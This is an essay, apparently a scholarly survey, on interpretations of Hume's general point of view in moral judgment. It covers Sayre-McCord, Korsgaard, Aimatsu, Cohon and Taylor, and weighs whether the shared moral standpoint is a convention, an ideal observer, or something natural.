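Aimatsu objects that Korsgaard's explanation gives people a reason to share some point of view but no reason to choose the one Hume describes. If a powerful landowner got his tenants to judge people exactly as he does, everyone would be spared the pain, yet nobody would think his viewpoint was the moral one. Sayre-McCord faces the same difficulty, because the tenants would also have settled their practical conflicts.

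### What a usable standard requires

Kawall quotes the passage in which Sayre-McCord measures the ideal observer against his three demands. Her point of view is "stable, and presumably univocal in its deliverances", which means that it yields one verdict for everyone, but it is "not sufficiently accessible". People who tried in earnest to work out what she would feel would come up with different answers, and they would be left with no common standard by which to coordinate what they do. (He admits in a note that everyone's best estimate of her response might conceivably be good enough.)

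A judge who takes up the general point of view has much less to find out. She sets aside her own plans and needs to know only how such a character usually affects the person who has it and his circle, which most people know from experience.

Annette Baier, another interpreter of Hume, had described the correction as a kind of balancing, in which judges close to the case sympathize with distant people and judges far from it sympathize with those close by. Sayre-McCord thinks every judge should instead sympathize with the same group. This suits his argument, since judges who sympathized with different people would have little reason to expect the same verdict.

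The circle is wider for a statesman than for a parent, but it doesn't vary with the judge. If two judges pick different circles, Sayre-McCord says, at least one of them hasn't taken up the general point of view. He presumes that the theory can handle such cases fairly easily, which seems optimistic. Suppose a minister is good for his country and cruel to his servants. Two people could agree on both points and still disagree about which circle matters more in judging the man. They could judge his statesmanship and his temper separately, but they would still need to agree on which traits belong with which circle.

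Even judges who look at the same people may not feel the same. Ben-Moshe cites the American moral philosopher Stephen Darwall, who objects that a judge can be nearer to some people in the circle than to others, just as he can be near to or far from the person he is judging, so his sympathy with them will be uneven too. Sayre-McCord relies here on Hume's claim that humanity is the same in everyone, and holds that only our humanity comes into play once we take up the general point of view. Ben-Moshe is unconvinced, because people plainly differ in how much they care about others.

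This objection is stronger against rankings than against simple verdicts. A very kind judge and a cold one can both be pleased by honesty and pained by cruelty, so they can agree that honesty is a virtue and cruelty a vice. But if they have to decide whether a man's generosity makes up for his temper, the strength of their feelings matters, and they may well disagree.

The three demands also allow too many standards. Judging everyone by their effects on the King of France would usually meet all three, and so would deferring to the landowner. If Sayre-McCord is right about accessibility, the need for a usable standard rules out the ideal observer, but it doesn't single out Hume's standard from the others people could use.

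The 2013 essay helps to fill this gap. According to Sayre-McCord, Hume starts from the moral judgments people actually make, along with their judgments of one another's judgments, and works back to a standard that would explain the pattern. People call those with the same kind of character equally virtuous, regardless of their luck or where they live. They don't praise anyone's character for its effects on the King of France. So the need for agreement explains why people share a standard, and the pattern of their judgments is evidence of which standard they share.

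### Three idealizations Hume does without

Sayre-McCord lists three idealizations that an ideal observer theory involves at least, and argues that the general point of view requires none of them.

An ideal observer would have full knowledge, including knowledge of everything that a person's character actually led to. Suppose a woman lends her neighbour the fare for a sea voyage, and he dies when the ship sinks. An observer who responded to the actual effects of her generosity would have to count his death against it. Someone who judges from the general point of view considers what generosity like hers usually does, and approves.

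An ideal observer would also be completely impartial, feeling equally for everybody. Hume calls the general point of view impartial too, but he requires judges only to set aside their own connection with the case. His judge feels for the people around the person she is judging. The judge doesn't fault a mother for feeding her own children, even if the food would have done more good for hungrier children elsewhere.

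The third is that the observer takes account of effects on everyone. This differs from impartiality, which concerns how evenly she cares about the people she considers, not how many people she considers. She could consider the whole human race and still have favourites, or be even-handed toward the members of one small family and ignore everybody else.

Leaving people out is probably the hardest of these departures to defend. Someone who believes pleasure is valuable whoever feels it will think Hume should have counted everyone affected. Sayre-McCord replies that this person has to explain what makes pleasure valuable, and that Hume will want to know what reason we have to care about outsiders if we feel neither sympathy nor any other sentiment on their behalf. That is a good reply to someone who thinks pleasure has value independently of all human feeling, but it is much weaker against an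 Englishman who does feel sorry for the French sailors his government has harmed, since Hume thinks sympathy can operate between any two human beings. Sayre-McCord's better reason for leaving the sailors out is that people who tried to trace a character's effects on everybody would seldom agree on the result.

Firth idealizes the observer further, and Brandt's later work suggests an observer who has been through "cognitive psychotherapy", his name for exposing one's desires to the facts vividly and repeatedly. Sayre-McCord thinks adding such requirements would only sharpen the contrast with Hume.

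In the 2013 essay, Sayre-McCord says that someone who takes up the general point of view must be informed, impartial and engaged by the welfare of others. This spectator is very close to Campbell's, so he and Campbell disagree partly about a label. They also disagree about whether Hume needs anything more ideal. Sayre-McCord thinks not, because his spectator already has the features that people need in a common standard, and further improvements would make her less useful to them.

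### The comparison with colour and size

Hume's comparison of moral judgment with eyesight is central to this reading. On one familiar account of colour, being blue just consists in looking a certain way to people with normal sight in normal light. "There is no independent standard", as Sayre-McCord puts it. On this account, we can't favour daylight because we have found that it shows the true colours of things, since we have no other way of discovering those colours to compare with what we see by day.

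So there must be some other reason for favouring daylight. Sayre-McCord says it is no accident that we settled on normally sighted people in daylight, though we could presumably have settled on something else. If we evolved to see ultraviolet light, or established other lighting that made it easy to tell more shades apart, we might well change the conditions. Two flowers that now count as the same yellow might then count as different colours, but that wouldn't mean anyone had been wrong about them before.

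He thinks that moral judgment works in a similar way. People favour the general point of view because they can share it despite their limited knowledge and affections, not because it reveals which traits are really virtues. They have no other method for checking its results. The choice isn't arbitrary, but it depends on facts that might have been different. Creatures who cared about everyone equally, and who could easily trace a character's effects on the whole world, might have good reason to use something much closer to an ideal observer.

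Hume compares moral judgment with judgments of size as well as colour, and size seems to fit the comparison badly, as the case of the ship suggested. Sayre-McCord insists that the comparison covers every property we discover by the senses. Hume gives him some support by saying that the way objects appear to our senses is "the original standard, by which we judge of them", and that we correct the appearance by reflection until our judgment is steady. If even judgments of size begin with how things look, a ship's length may be less independent of our ways of judging than it seems. Most readers will probably still find colour more convincing, since anyone can measure a ship with a rope. But Sayre-McCord doesn't need the comparison with size, because if moral judgment works as colour judgment does, a point of view that people favour for practical reasons can also determine which of their judgments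 are correct.

Sayre-McCord also uses colour to show how much ordinary talk depends on a shared standard. Even when a woman tells a friend only that a box looks red to her, the friend has to know what looking red is, which he explains as looking the way certain things look in conditions that both of them treat as standard. Once they share that standard, they can talk about colours in bad light, or when neither can see what the other sees, by working out how things would look in good light.

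People can often do this without ever having been in the favoured conditions. Goodine has never seen the pitcher's mound at his local baseball stadium from directly above, but he has seen it from many other angles and judges that it is round. Hume's reader judges Brutus in much the same way, without having been near him. The analogy is limited because people can ask whether their way of judging character is itself morally good, whereas it makes no sense to ask what colour our standard of colour is.

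### Approved and approvable

Sayre-McCord's shared standard is a standard of correctness, as an ideal observer's would be, and not just a way of getting along. In the 2013 essay, he distinguishes what people happen to approve of from what is "approvable", meaning that it deserves approval. He thinks Hume needs this distinction to explain how someone can be wrong in thinking a trait is a virtue. He says the judgment that a trait is a virtue is correct if and only if the trait would win approval from the appropriate point of view.

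A charming swindler may be popular with his whole town and still not be approvable, because anyone who considered what swindlers usually do to the people who deal with them would disapprove of him. A sister can make a similar mistake in private if she calls her brother's temper spirited and the same temper in a neighbour vicious. Sayre-McCord grants that personal ties often influence our judgments in this way, but says that those judgments are then wrong by our own standard. The sister can therefore see that she has been unfair to the neighbour without accepting anyone else's morality.

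Ben-Moshe accordingly counts Sayre-McCord among the interpreters who think that the general point of view constitutes the standard of virtue. Sayre-McCord is therefore closer to ideal observer theorists than he might appear. Both hold that a trait is a virtue if and only if a suitable spectator would approve of it, but they disagree about which spectator is suitable and why her approval has authority over us.

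An ideal observer theorist might say that the observer has authority because she is free of the ignorance and bias that make ordinary people unreliable. Enoch's doubt about idealizing applies to this answer. As Ben-Moshe summarizes the reasoning, we usually trust well-placed observers because their responses are good evidence of facts that don't depend on those responses. A witness close to an accident, for example, is a better guide to what happened. But if the ideal observer's response is what makes a trait a virtue, there is no independent fact for her to be reliable about, so the theorist needs a different reason for making her ideal.

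Sayre-McCord can give a different reason for the spectator's authority. People have good reason to regulate their judgments by a standard they can share, and the spectator's features are the ones that make it shareable. But Hume was trying both to explain people's moral practice and to justify it, and Sayre-McCord warns that an explanation of any widespread moral view is likely to explain a view that many of us find inadequate in some important way. He hopes that whatever explains our practice of judging will also justify it in our own eyes. Explanation and justification can't be entirely separate, he argues, because there must be some explanation of why we hold even the views we consider justified.

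That is true, but it doesn't show that the need for agreement justifies the standard. People who urgently need a common standard can still settle on a bad one. In the 2013 essay, Sayre-McCord therefore adds the requirement that people approve of the standard when they judge it by that same standard.

### Natural and artificial virtues

Hume divides the virtues into natural ones, such as benevolence, and artificial ones, such as justice, which depend on human conventions. Sayre-McCord's reading seems to threaten this division. If benevolence is a virtue because it wins approval from a point of view that people adopted for their common purposes, then it too appears to depend on a convention. J. L. Mackie had already argued in *Hume's Moral Theory* (1980) that the division breaks down once we see the parallels between the two kinds.

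Sayre-McCord thinks Mackie was wrong. He distinguishes what it takes to identify and approve of a trait from what it takes for the trait to count as a virtue. Suppose a woman takes in a hungry child. Her neighbours can see what she is doing and approve of her for it even if they have no rules of property, contracts or courts. But if a poor man repaid a loan to a miser, onlookers without rules about ownership and debt would see only a poor man giving coins to a rich one, and they would have no honesty to admire. So we need conventions to identify and approve of justice, but not benevolence.

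Yet both traits count as virtues, on his account, only because people properly approve of them "within a conventional system of approbation". The neighbours naturally feel warmth toward the woman, but they could easily feel more or less of it toward an equally kind stranger. When they call her virtuous, they are claiming that she would win approval from a point of view that other people can share.

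Aimatsu also holds that the general point of view is artificial, but distinguishes natural from artificial virtues slightly differently. On this account, Hume's distinction concerns only the motives that lead people to act virtuously, so the evaluation of both kinds of virtue can be artificial. This is difficult to accept because Hume says that "our sense of some virtues is artificial, and that of others natural", and "sense" there seems to refer to the feeling of approval, not to the motive. Sayre-McCord's account fits the sentence better, because he holds that part of the difference lies in how we come to approve of the two kinds of trait.

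The kind woman's neighbours liked her for her kindness, but on his version it isn't obvious that her kindness was already a virtue if they lived before anyone had a shared moral standard. Sayre-McCord's comparison with colour suggests that it was. We apply our standard of colour to things that existed before anyone settled on it, and we readily say that grass was green then.

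## Whether the shared viewpoint is an artifice or arises naturally

If people adopted the general point of view because they needed a common standard, as Sayre-McCord thinks, then it looks like something they made. Hume used the word "convention" for arrangements that people arrive at together without making promises, but he never applied it to the general point of view.

If the shared viewpoint is a convention, people might have settled on a different one, and each person's reason for using it depends at least partly on other people using it too. If it arises from human feeling without any such convention, someone could have reason to judge fairly even if nobody around them did.

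### What Hume meant by a convention

In *Of the origin of justice and property*, Hume defines a convention as "a general sense of common interest" that the members of a society express to one another, and that leads them to regulate their conduct by rules. He denies that a convention is a promise, because he thinks promises themselves depend on conventions. His example is two men rowing a boat. Neither has promised the other anything, but each pulls his oar assuming the other will too. If one stopped, the other would have little reason to go on.

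Property has the same structure. I leave your goods alone provided you leave mine alone, and we both know this. The rule develops slowly, as people learn how inconvenient it is to break it and grow confident that others will follow it. Hume thinks that languages and the use of gold and silver as money arose in the same way. A merchant accepts a coin for goods worth far more than the metal because he expects the next merchant to accept it too.

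An act that follows a convention may do harm by itself, even though everyone benefits from the whole system of such acts. When a good man restores a great fortune to a miser, for example, he acts justly, but the public is worse off. In an appendix to the *Enquiry*, Hume turns this into something like a test. If a practice benefits people when all of them do their part but "loses all advantage if only one perform", it can only have come from a convention.

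### How well the viewpoint fits

The general point of view serves a common interest, since everybody wants to be able to talk about people on reasonable terms. People also know that they share this interest. According to Hume, they run into contradictions "in society and conversation", so they learn the inconvenience of judging from their own positions much as they learn the inconvenience of theft. And the man in the *Enquiry* who calls someone vicious expects his audience to agree with him, which is close to the rower's supposition that the other man will pull his oar.

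The test in the appendix is harder to pass. Suppose a shopkeeper judges people fairly in a town where nobody else does. Her neighbours will seldom agree with her, so she loses much of the benefit. But Hume also says that our own situation is in "continual fluctuation". If she judged only from her present position, she would praise a supplier while he gave her credit and condemn him when he stopped. A steady viewpoint prevents these reversals, whatever her neighbours do. A man who rows alone with one oar gets no comparable benefit. So the viewpoint loses much, but not all, of its advantage when only one person uses it.

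The comparison with eyesight also suggests that part of the correction needs no convention. A castaway who sees a ship allows for distance in judging its size, though he has nobody to tell about it. He would need a convention only to have a word for that size. Aimatsu reports that Páll Árdal explained the artificiality of the viewpoint indirectly, through the conventions of language. That seems right about the words, since English speakers do have a convention that "vicious" isn't just a name for one's enemies. It is less clear that they needed a convention before they could have any use for such a word.

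Showing that the general point of view is better than the alternatives does not by itself rule out that it is a convention. Hume insists in *Justice, whether a natural or artificial virtue?* that the rules of justice are artificial but "not arbitrary", and the same could be true of the general point of view.

Hume's silence is a more serious problem, and Aimatsu, who argues at length that the viewpoint comes from a convention, admits it. In the same section of the *Treatise* that introduces the general point of view, Hume calls justice, allegiance, the laws of nations, modesty and good manners "mere human contrivances for the interest of society", but he doesn't include the viewpoint. He may not have noticed the parallel, or he may have noticed it and thought it failed.

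### The pain of disagreement

Korsgaard's explanation of why people want a shared viewpoint does not depend on a convention. On her account, people who disagree about someone catch each other's feelings, and the clash of feelings is painful.

There is good support for this in what Hume, in *Of the love of fame*, says about sympathy. We receive other people's feelings even when they are contrary to our own. He counts hatred and esteem among the passions that he gets more from other people than from his own temperament. Even men of great judgment, he thinks, find it hard to hold out against their friends and daily companions. So if two friends disagree about a third person, each will be of two minds about him, and it would be natural for them to want this to stop. (Hume's violent lover is hurt by blame directed at himself, so Korsgaard has to extend the example to disagreements about other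 people. It seems a fair extension.)

But the same section of the *Treatise* limits how much the pain can explain. Hume adds that the criticism has no effect on the lover if he despises the critic or sees that the critic is joking. We are mostly indifferent to the contempt of people whose judgment we don't value. So the pain gives someone a reason to seek agreement with her friends, but if she looks down on the people who disagree with her, she can avoid the pain by continuing to look down on them.

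Sympathy might also end the pain of disagreement without any general point of view. Hume thinks sympathy is why people of the same nation tend to have similar temperaments and ways of thinking. If it can do that, it can bring neighbours to the same opinion of someone without their considering his circle. Villagers who had talked each other into hating a foreigner, for example, would not suffer the pain of disagreeing about him.

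Korsgaard (2008, first published 1999), in *The General Point of View*, gives a fuller answer that doesn't rest on pain. She thinks that approval is a calm form of love directed at a person's character, and that character is a kind of cause which we construct from the general point of view. We take up that viewpoint to see people as agents with characters, and so as possible objects of love. From my own point of view, my landlord may be little more than a series of things that have happened to me. To see him as generous or mean, I have to consider how he regularly treats the people who deal with him. If that is why people take up the general point of view, it explains why they don't judge by the interests of the King of France, from which they would learn very little about the landlord.

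Aimatsu places Elizabeth Radcliffe and William Davie with Korsgaard among the interpreters who look for a natural motive. These interpreters needn't think the moral standard is independent of what people do. Radcliffe argues in *Hume on the Nature of Morality* that Hume derives a normative ethics from human practices and holds that we connect facts with values by feeling, not by reasoning.

### The parallel with property

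Aimatsu accepts that disagreement hurts, but thinks that the wish to avoid this pain would by itself start a new quarrel. The wish is self-interested, and the most comfortable agreement for me would be one in which everyone adopted my opinion. Hume says that people can take up even an enemy's viewpoint, so they could presumably take up mine. Everyone else can reason the same way, so each of us has a reason to hold out for the viewpoint we prefer.

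Aimatsu's solution follows Hume's account of property step by step.

| Step | Property, according to Hume | The viewpoint, according to Aimatsu |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Need | People can't supply their wants alone; society gives them more strength, skill and security | Disagreement hurts; a shared viewpoint would end it |
| Early experience | Children learn the advantages of society in the family | People who are close often agree, and enjoy agreeing |
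| Obstacle in human nature | People favour themselves, their families and their friends | People favour their own points of view |
| Obstacle in circumstances | Goods are scarce and easily change hands | Countless points of view could serve as the shared one |
| Remedy | Each leaves others' goods alone, expecting them to do the same | Each judges from the viewpoint of the circle, expecting others to do the same |

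Aimatsu adds that agreement is pleasant as well as painless, because Hume thinks we naturally love people who resemble us and every pleasure fades without company. Only people who talk to one another need to take part in the convention, just as speakers of a language needn't all belong to one society. Once they have the rule, following it serves their shared interest, and they come to disapprove of people who break it, as they disapprove of thieves. That would explain why a biased judgment seems wrong and not merely unhelpful.

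The parallel with property is weakest when it comes to the obstacles to agreement. If I take your coat, you no longer have it, but you don't lose a point of view when I adopt it. Hume also thinks the desire for possessions is dangerous in a way no other passion is, calling it "insatiable, perpetual, universal, and directly destructive of society". He says that once people have settled the rule about possessions, "little or nothing" remains to be done to establish harmony. He could hardly have written this if he thought people would fight as hard over viewpoints as over land.

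Language would have been a better model than property. People who speak different dialects may each prefer their own, but they would rather have a common language than none, and they can develop one gradually, without conquest. Since Hume also counts language as a convention, Aimatsu's conclusion can hold without some of the parallel with property.

Aimatsu also discusses earlier interpreters who thought the viewpoint was artificial. Baier wrote that "some artifice, in the sense of thoughtful design and contrivance", seems to be involved in it. Artifice in this sense differs from convention, because a convention like the rowers' needs no design, and one person could design a way of judging alone. Mackie and Tito Magri argued by elimination that nobody can explain the viewpoint without social artifice. Their argument depends on having ruled out every natural explanation, and both men wrote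 before Korsgaard published hers.

### Why this viewpoint and not another

A convention could explain why people keep to a shared viewpoint once they have one, but it doesn't explain why they chose the viewpoint of the circle of the person being judged.

Aimatsu bases the answer on Hume's remark that we judge virtue and vice by "the natural and usual force of the passions". According to Hume, people naturally feel most affection for their own children, less for nephews, less still for cousins and least for strangers, and our sense of duty follows the same order. We blame a man who cares only about his family, but also one who puts a chance acquaintance before them. People everywhere can observe this partiality, so Aimatsu argues that when they need a common standard, they can most easily settle on one that allows for it and considers only the narrow circle in which a person moves. Aimatsu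 also endorses Charlotte Brown's remark that, in the natural virtues, what is normal in human nature coincides with what is pleasant and useful, which would make allowing for partiality more than a concession to weakness.

I expect human partiality to explain what we demand of the man we are judging, but not whose feelings we should share while we judge him. It is a reason not to call him vicious for feeding his own children first. By itself, it could equally be a reason to let each judge favour her own friends. The need for agreement rules that out, but it doesn't rule out judging everyone by the interests of one powerful landowner.

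Hume gives a shorter explanation. He says that once we have left our own position, we can't settle anywhere else "so commodiously", or conveniently, as in sympathy with the people who deal with the person we are considering. Suppose a dozen people are discussing a doctor. They all know that her skill and temper make her patients better or worse off. If each of them sets aside his own dealings with her, the patients are the obvious people to think about. The group can settle on them without anyone proposing it, but someone would have to propose the landowner and persuade the others.

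This gives convention a smaller role than Aimatsu thinks. The landowner would have to keep up the pressure on his tenants, who would probably stop judging by his interests soon after he left. People need much less pressure to consider the doctor's patients, because they tend to sympathize with the patients once they set their own interests aside. They may still need to agree on how wide a circle of people to consider, as with the minister who is good for England and bad for France.

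Aimatsu accepts that the boundary can move, and that there is therefore no fixed general point of view. People revise their idea of how partial human beings are when they meet counterexamples, and the partiality itself may be changing. Aimatsu suggests that this may be why people abolished slavery. Aimatsu concedes that a movable boundary may make agreement difficult, but thinks we could never agree at all without trying to take up the viewpoint.

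The example of slavery shows that a person's "circle" can mean either the people he regularly deals with or the people we can expect him to care about. Under the first meaning, the people a planter enslaved were always in his circle, and judges who ignored them were misapplying the standard. Only under the second meaning did the circle have to widen before the standard could condemn him. Hume mostly writes as if he intends the first meaning. He says that we praise or blame someone for the influence of his character on those "who have an intercourse with" him, whether they are our countrymen or foreigners. But he explains the circle's narrowness by the limits of human generosity, which fits the second meaning better.

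### Saying the right thing and feeling it

An interest in agreement gives people a reason to say what others will accept. A courtier can call his rival honourable because the people around him expect it, but he can't make himself feel approval just because it would be useful.

Hume faced a similar gap in his account of justice, and he filled it in two steps. According to Hume, self-interest first leads people to establish the rules. Then sympathy with the people whom injustice harms makes us disapprove of it, even when it is too far away to affect us. Aimatsu uses the second step to explain why we disapprove of biased judges. But this doesn't explain why a fair judge should feel anything about the doctor. For that she has to sympathize with the patients. A convention may get her to think about them, but it can't supply the sympathy. (If Chamberlain is right that moral feelings arise automatically,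 a convention would only need to govern what she says.)

Hume makes much the same point about politicians. They can extend people's natural feelings beyond their original bounds but can't create them, and without nature's help words like "honourable" would be as unintelligible as an unknown language. This is a problem for anyone who treats morality as entirely conventional. Frimpong-Mansoh (2001) comes close to that view in *A Humean Naturalistic Moral Theory*, which says moral institutions result from a communal agreement to adopt general rules for common interests. Such an agreement would need some natural approval to build on.

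Stewart (1976), in *The Moral Point of View*, takes Hume to claim that people must take up a general point of view before they can have moral feelings at all. If she is right and the viewpoint is a convention, nobody had moral feelings before the convention existed. Hume says in *Moral distinctions deriv'd from a moral sense* that no nation, and no person in any nation, has ever been entirely without such feelings. This doesn't settle whether the viewpoint is a convention, because every nation has had a language too, and Hume thinks human beings have lived in some kind of society from the start.

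Cruise (2020), in *The Elements of a Humean Theory of Justice*, reads Hume as holding that justice comes from conventions that solve important shared problems in a way we would approve of from the general point of view. If that viewpoint is itself a convention, people are using one convention to judge others. They can do this, just as they can use language to discuss grammar. But the viewpoint can't have authority simply because it is a convention, since a cruel system of property could be one too.

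### The natural sense of virtue

Hume's remark that our sense of some virtues is natural counts against Aimatsu, who replies that Hume was distinguishing only between motives. The remark begins with "perhaps", which may be a reason not to put much weight on it. But Hume drops the "perhaps" at the start of his next section, where he says some virtues "produce pleasure and approbation by means of an artifice". That phrase is plainly about the judge's feeling.

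A later passage is more helpful to Aimatsu. There Hume says that the "only difference" between justice and the natural virtues is that each act of a natural virtue does good by itself and is the object of some natural passion, while a single act of justice may do harm. He doesn't mention any difference in how we judge them.

Still, if people needed the general point of view to have any sense of virtue, and the viewpoint were an artifice in the way that property is, their sense of every virtue would be artificial, which Hume denies. Sayre-McCord's distinction between approving of a trait and its counting as a virtue avoids the problem, but it may be simpler to say that people can have some sense of virtue without the viewpoint. Hume describes "natural uncultivated ideas of morality" that people have before they establish property, and says that these ideas reinforce our partiality instead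 of correcting it. People with no other moral ideas could still blame a father for neglecting his child, though they would blame him less if he were a friend. On this reading, they have a natural but biased sense of virtue, which they may correct partly by convention.

The contrast between nature and artifice is not very sharp in Hume. He writes that "Mankind is an inventive species", and that an obvious and absolutely necessary invention may as properly be called natural as anything that comes directly from instinct. Korsgaard, in *Natural Motives and the Motive of Duty*, argues that he nonetheless treats benevolence as natural in a way that keeping agreements is not, because his conception of action has no room for genuinely shared action. Each of his two rowers pulls because he expects the other to pull. She contrasts this with Immanuel Kant's view, on which people can act together in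 a fuller sense and keeping an agreement is as natural as doing someone good. If Kant was right about that, agreeing on how to judge a neighbour might be as natural as helping him.

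## Readings that reject the choice between convention and ideal

Hume expected people to agree once they took up the general point of view, because he thought the interests of a person's circle would look the same to every spectator. Several interpreters think that considering the circle's interests can't produce this agreement. Most of them have ended up reading the general point of view as neither a convention nor the standpoint of an ideal observer, or as a little of both.

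### Where the circle fails to produce agreement

A merchant may be patient with his customers and savage with his apprentices. Both groups deal with him regularly, so both belong to his circle. A judge who sympathizes with the customers will approve of him, but one who sympathizes with the apprentices will not. Ben-Moshe, who collects objections to the circle, finds this one in Annette Baier and Rachel Cohon, an American interpreter of Hume.

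Cohon also points out that a single trait can affect people differently. The merchant's bluntness may amuse an old sailor but distress a nervous clerk. Every judge might know about both reactions and still not know what to conclude, since Hume gives no rule for weighing the sailor's amusement against the clerk's distress.

The people in the circle may also be biased, a point Ben-Moshe takes from Taylor's *Hume on the Standard of Virtue* (2002). Some of a foreign doctor's patients may dislike foreigners so much that they get no pleasure from her company, however pleasant she is, and a judge who sympathizes with them will feel cold toward her too. How much this matters depends on whose feelings set the standard. Taylor thinks that in the *Treatise* the feelings of the people in the circle set it, so the patients' prejudice would become part of the standard, whereas Ben-Moshe thinks the spectators'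 feelings set it. A spectator can at least see that the doctor has cured her patients, whether or not they are glad it was her, and can approve of her skill because it is useful. It is harder for a spectator to approve of her good company, because a person is agreeable to others only if she pleases them.

Darwall objects that a judge may be closer to some members of the circle than to others. This objection applies even if everybody has the same facts and nobody in the circle is prejudiced. An apprentice's aunt can set aside any stake she has in the merchant's business, but she will still picture her nephew more vividly than the other boys. Ignoring the circle and considering only the merchant's own happiness would not help either, because, as Ben-Moshe notes, judges also differ in how close they are to him and how much they know about what is good for him.

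Sayre-McCord would reply that two judges who consider different people can't both have taken up the general point of view. A dispute about the merchant would then show only that at least one of them hasn't fully taken it up.

This is fair, but the judges still need a way to find out which of them has the right group. Sayre-McCord says in a note that the answer depends on the type of character and on "what information is mutually accessible". The second condition is awkward because, if the merchant hides his treatment of the apprentices well enough, everyone can learn only about his treatment of the customers. The judges would then be correct to call him kind, though most people would rather say that he had fooled them.

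### The appeal to humanity

When two judges consider the same people and still feel differently, Sayre-McCord falls back on Hume's claim that humanity is the same in everyone.

Ben-Moshe objects that this depends on what Hume means by "humanity", and that neither of the likely meanings helps. Kate Abramson takes it to be what the *Treatise* calls extensive sympathy. If this means the corrected sympathy we are supposed to reach from the general point of view, the reply assumes what the objectors doubt, that people's sympathy becomes uniform when they correct it. Remy Debes takes humanity to be a kind of benevolence, a standing concern for other people's good. But people differ in how benevolent they are, and leaving his own point of view doesn't make a cold man benevolent.

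Hume is more cautious in places, saying that every man concurs in the principle of humanity "in some degree" and that the human heart will never be "wholly indifferent to public good". This weaker claim is easier to believe, and it may be all he needs to explain why nearly everyone calls cruelty a vice. But it doesn't help much with the merchant, because a judge whose humanity makes her wish both the customers and the apprentices well may still not know what to think of a man who serves one group and torments the other.

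### Explaining agreement without justifying it

Cohon takes Hume to be explaining why people's moral judgments agree as much as they do, not trying to say what would justify them. On her reading, cases like the merchant's do much less damage to his theory. People do argue about men like the merchant, but an explanation of why people mostly agree doesn't have to show that they always will.

Her account of how the viewpoint works starts from two of Hume's other claims that seem to conflict with it. He insists that moral judgments come from feeling and not from reason. But someone who judges Brutus only by working out what she would feel if she lived near him is drawing a conclusion from experience, which Hume assigns to reason. He also holds in the *Treatise* that passions don't represent anything, so a feeling of admiration for Brutus can't be more or less accurate in the way a portrait of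 him can. Hume therefore can't recommend the general point of view by saying that the feelings we have from it represent people more accurately.

Cohon answers the first difficulty by holding that we actually feel something whenever we think about a person from the general point of view. According to the encyclopedia entry, the judge sympathizes with each of the people who deal with the person, and so comes to feel the pleasure or uneasiness she imagines they would feel. This new feeling may blend with the one she had before, or she may have two feelings about the same person. A teacher who lost a promotion to a colleague may resent her but warm to her when he thinks about her pupils. He already approves of her, even though he also resents her, so he doesn't have to predict that he would approve of her if he were less bitter.

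This makes good sense of Hume's remark that we sometimes correct our language but not our sentiments. The stubborn sentiment is the old resentment, which remains while the teacher's words express the other feeling. The account fits less well with the historian who correctly predicts that Brutus's companions would have warmed to him but feels nothing himself. Cohon would have to say either that the historian hasn't yet made a moral judgment or that his feeling is too faint to notice. The second answer has some support in Hume's view that moral feelings are usually calm and easily mistaken for conclusions of reason.

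As for the second difficulty, Cohon thinks that people who take up the common point of view also form beliefs about what a trait will cause, such as how much love or hatred it will win someone. Unlike feelings, these beliefs can be true or false. A master who enjoys his footman's insolent jokes may expect everyone to like the man, and then find that his other servants are leaving. He would have predicted this if he had considered the footman from the common point of view. So the viewpoint is useful even to someone whose neighbours never adopt it, which a pure convention wouldn't be, and it helps him predict the reactions of ordinary people rather than ideal observers.

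A moral belief can also outlast the feeling it came from. On Cohon's view, the belief is an idea copied from the feeling, as our idea of heat is copied from the sensation of heat, and it represents the person we judge as having the quality we felt.

Ben-Moshe objects that Hume did care whether moral judgments are correct. He points out that Hume writes of a "just sentiment of morals", mentions a "rule of right", and allows that someone's moral taste can be right or wrong. The last two remarks are weaker evidence than they look. The remark about taste comes from a note in the *Treatise* where Hume puts off explaining what a right taste would be, and adds that people's sentiments are uniform enough to make the question unimportant. In the *Enquiry* he speaks of the rule of right "which is established", and he may mean only the rule that people have. His change of mind about Brutus is better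 evidence, because he plainly thought the earlier admirers had got something wrong. Cohon can agree that they were wrong about the effects of killing tyrants, but she can't so easily say that someone with all the right beliefs has the wrong feeling.

Ben-Moshe adds that most moral theorists want to know whether our judgments are justified, not just why they converge. That gives theorists a reason to want more than Cohon finds in Hume, but no reason to think Hume provided it.

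### A standard made in conversation

Taylor thinks that Hume did provide more, but in the *Enquiry*. Though most admirers of his moral philosophy have ranked that book below the *Treatise*, she argues that its account of moral evaluation is more sophisticated. In her view, the method of correction in the *Treatise* doesn't show why feelings that conform to the standard should count as moral judgments. The foreign doctor's case suggests why someone might think so. Even if a judge sympathized very accurately with prejudiced patients, nobody would have much reason to trust his verdict.

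On Taylor's reading of the *Enquiry*, people construct a common point of view by talking and arguing, drawing on their own experience of human character. They no longer rely on the responses of a person's circle to make that person's character look the same to all of them. Constructing the common view requires certain virtues of good judgment, and the norms for those virtues have their own cultural history. She therefore connects moral authority with public debate among people whose outlooks differ.

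If the two villagers who disagreed about the strict schoolmaster tried this, the one who thought of the successful pupils would hear about the ones who lie awake, and the other would hear what became of the pupils later. Either might ask whether the other had a grudge against the school. They could reach an opinion that neither held at the start, and it would probably be better informed than either of their first opinions.

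The *Enquiry* gives this reading some support. Ben-Moshe observes that Hume's discussion of the common point of view in that work doesn't mention a circle. Hume also asks for all the relevant facts, and often for a good deal of reasoning, before we approve or blame. But Ben-Moshe notes that where Hume brings in conversation, he is mainly concerned with general standards of virtue and vice. People might need to talk to settle that cruelty in a teacher is a vice, but Hume doesn't say that they have to confer before deciding whether a particular teacher is cruel.

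It is also unclear what the discussion accomplishes. A trait may be a virtue because a community has discussed it and agreed to approve of it. Or discussion may be how people try to approach the conditions for judging well, in which case they might all agree and still be wrong. Philip Reed comes nearer to the first view in *What's Wrong with Monkish Virtues?*, arguing that Hume ultimately lets consensus decide controversial cases of which traits are virtues. (The monkish virtues are fasting, penance and the like, which Hume thought useless and disagreeable.) Ben-Moshe prefers the second view, but thinks it still needs an account of who may take part in the discussion and how anyone could tell that the discussion had succeeded.

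### What conversation does in the *Enquiry*

Taylor also relies on a sentence from *Why Utility pleases*, where Hume writes that the "intercourse of sentiments" among people who live and talk together "makes us form" a fixed, general standard for judging characters. Hume seems to be saying that people produce the standard by exchanging opinions.

Ben-Moshe points out that the sentence could mean nearly the reverse. If someone says that his desire for ice cream makes him go to the ice cream parlour every Saturday, he means that he goes there to satisfy the desire, not that the desire is his means of getting there. Hume may likewise mean that people want to exchange sentiments and form a standard so that they can.

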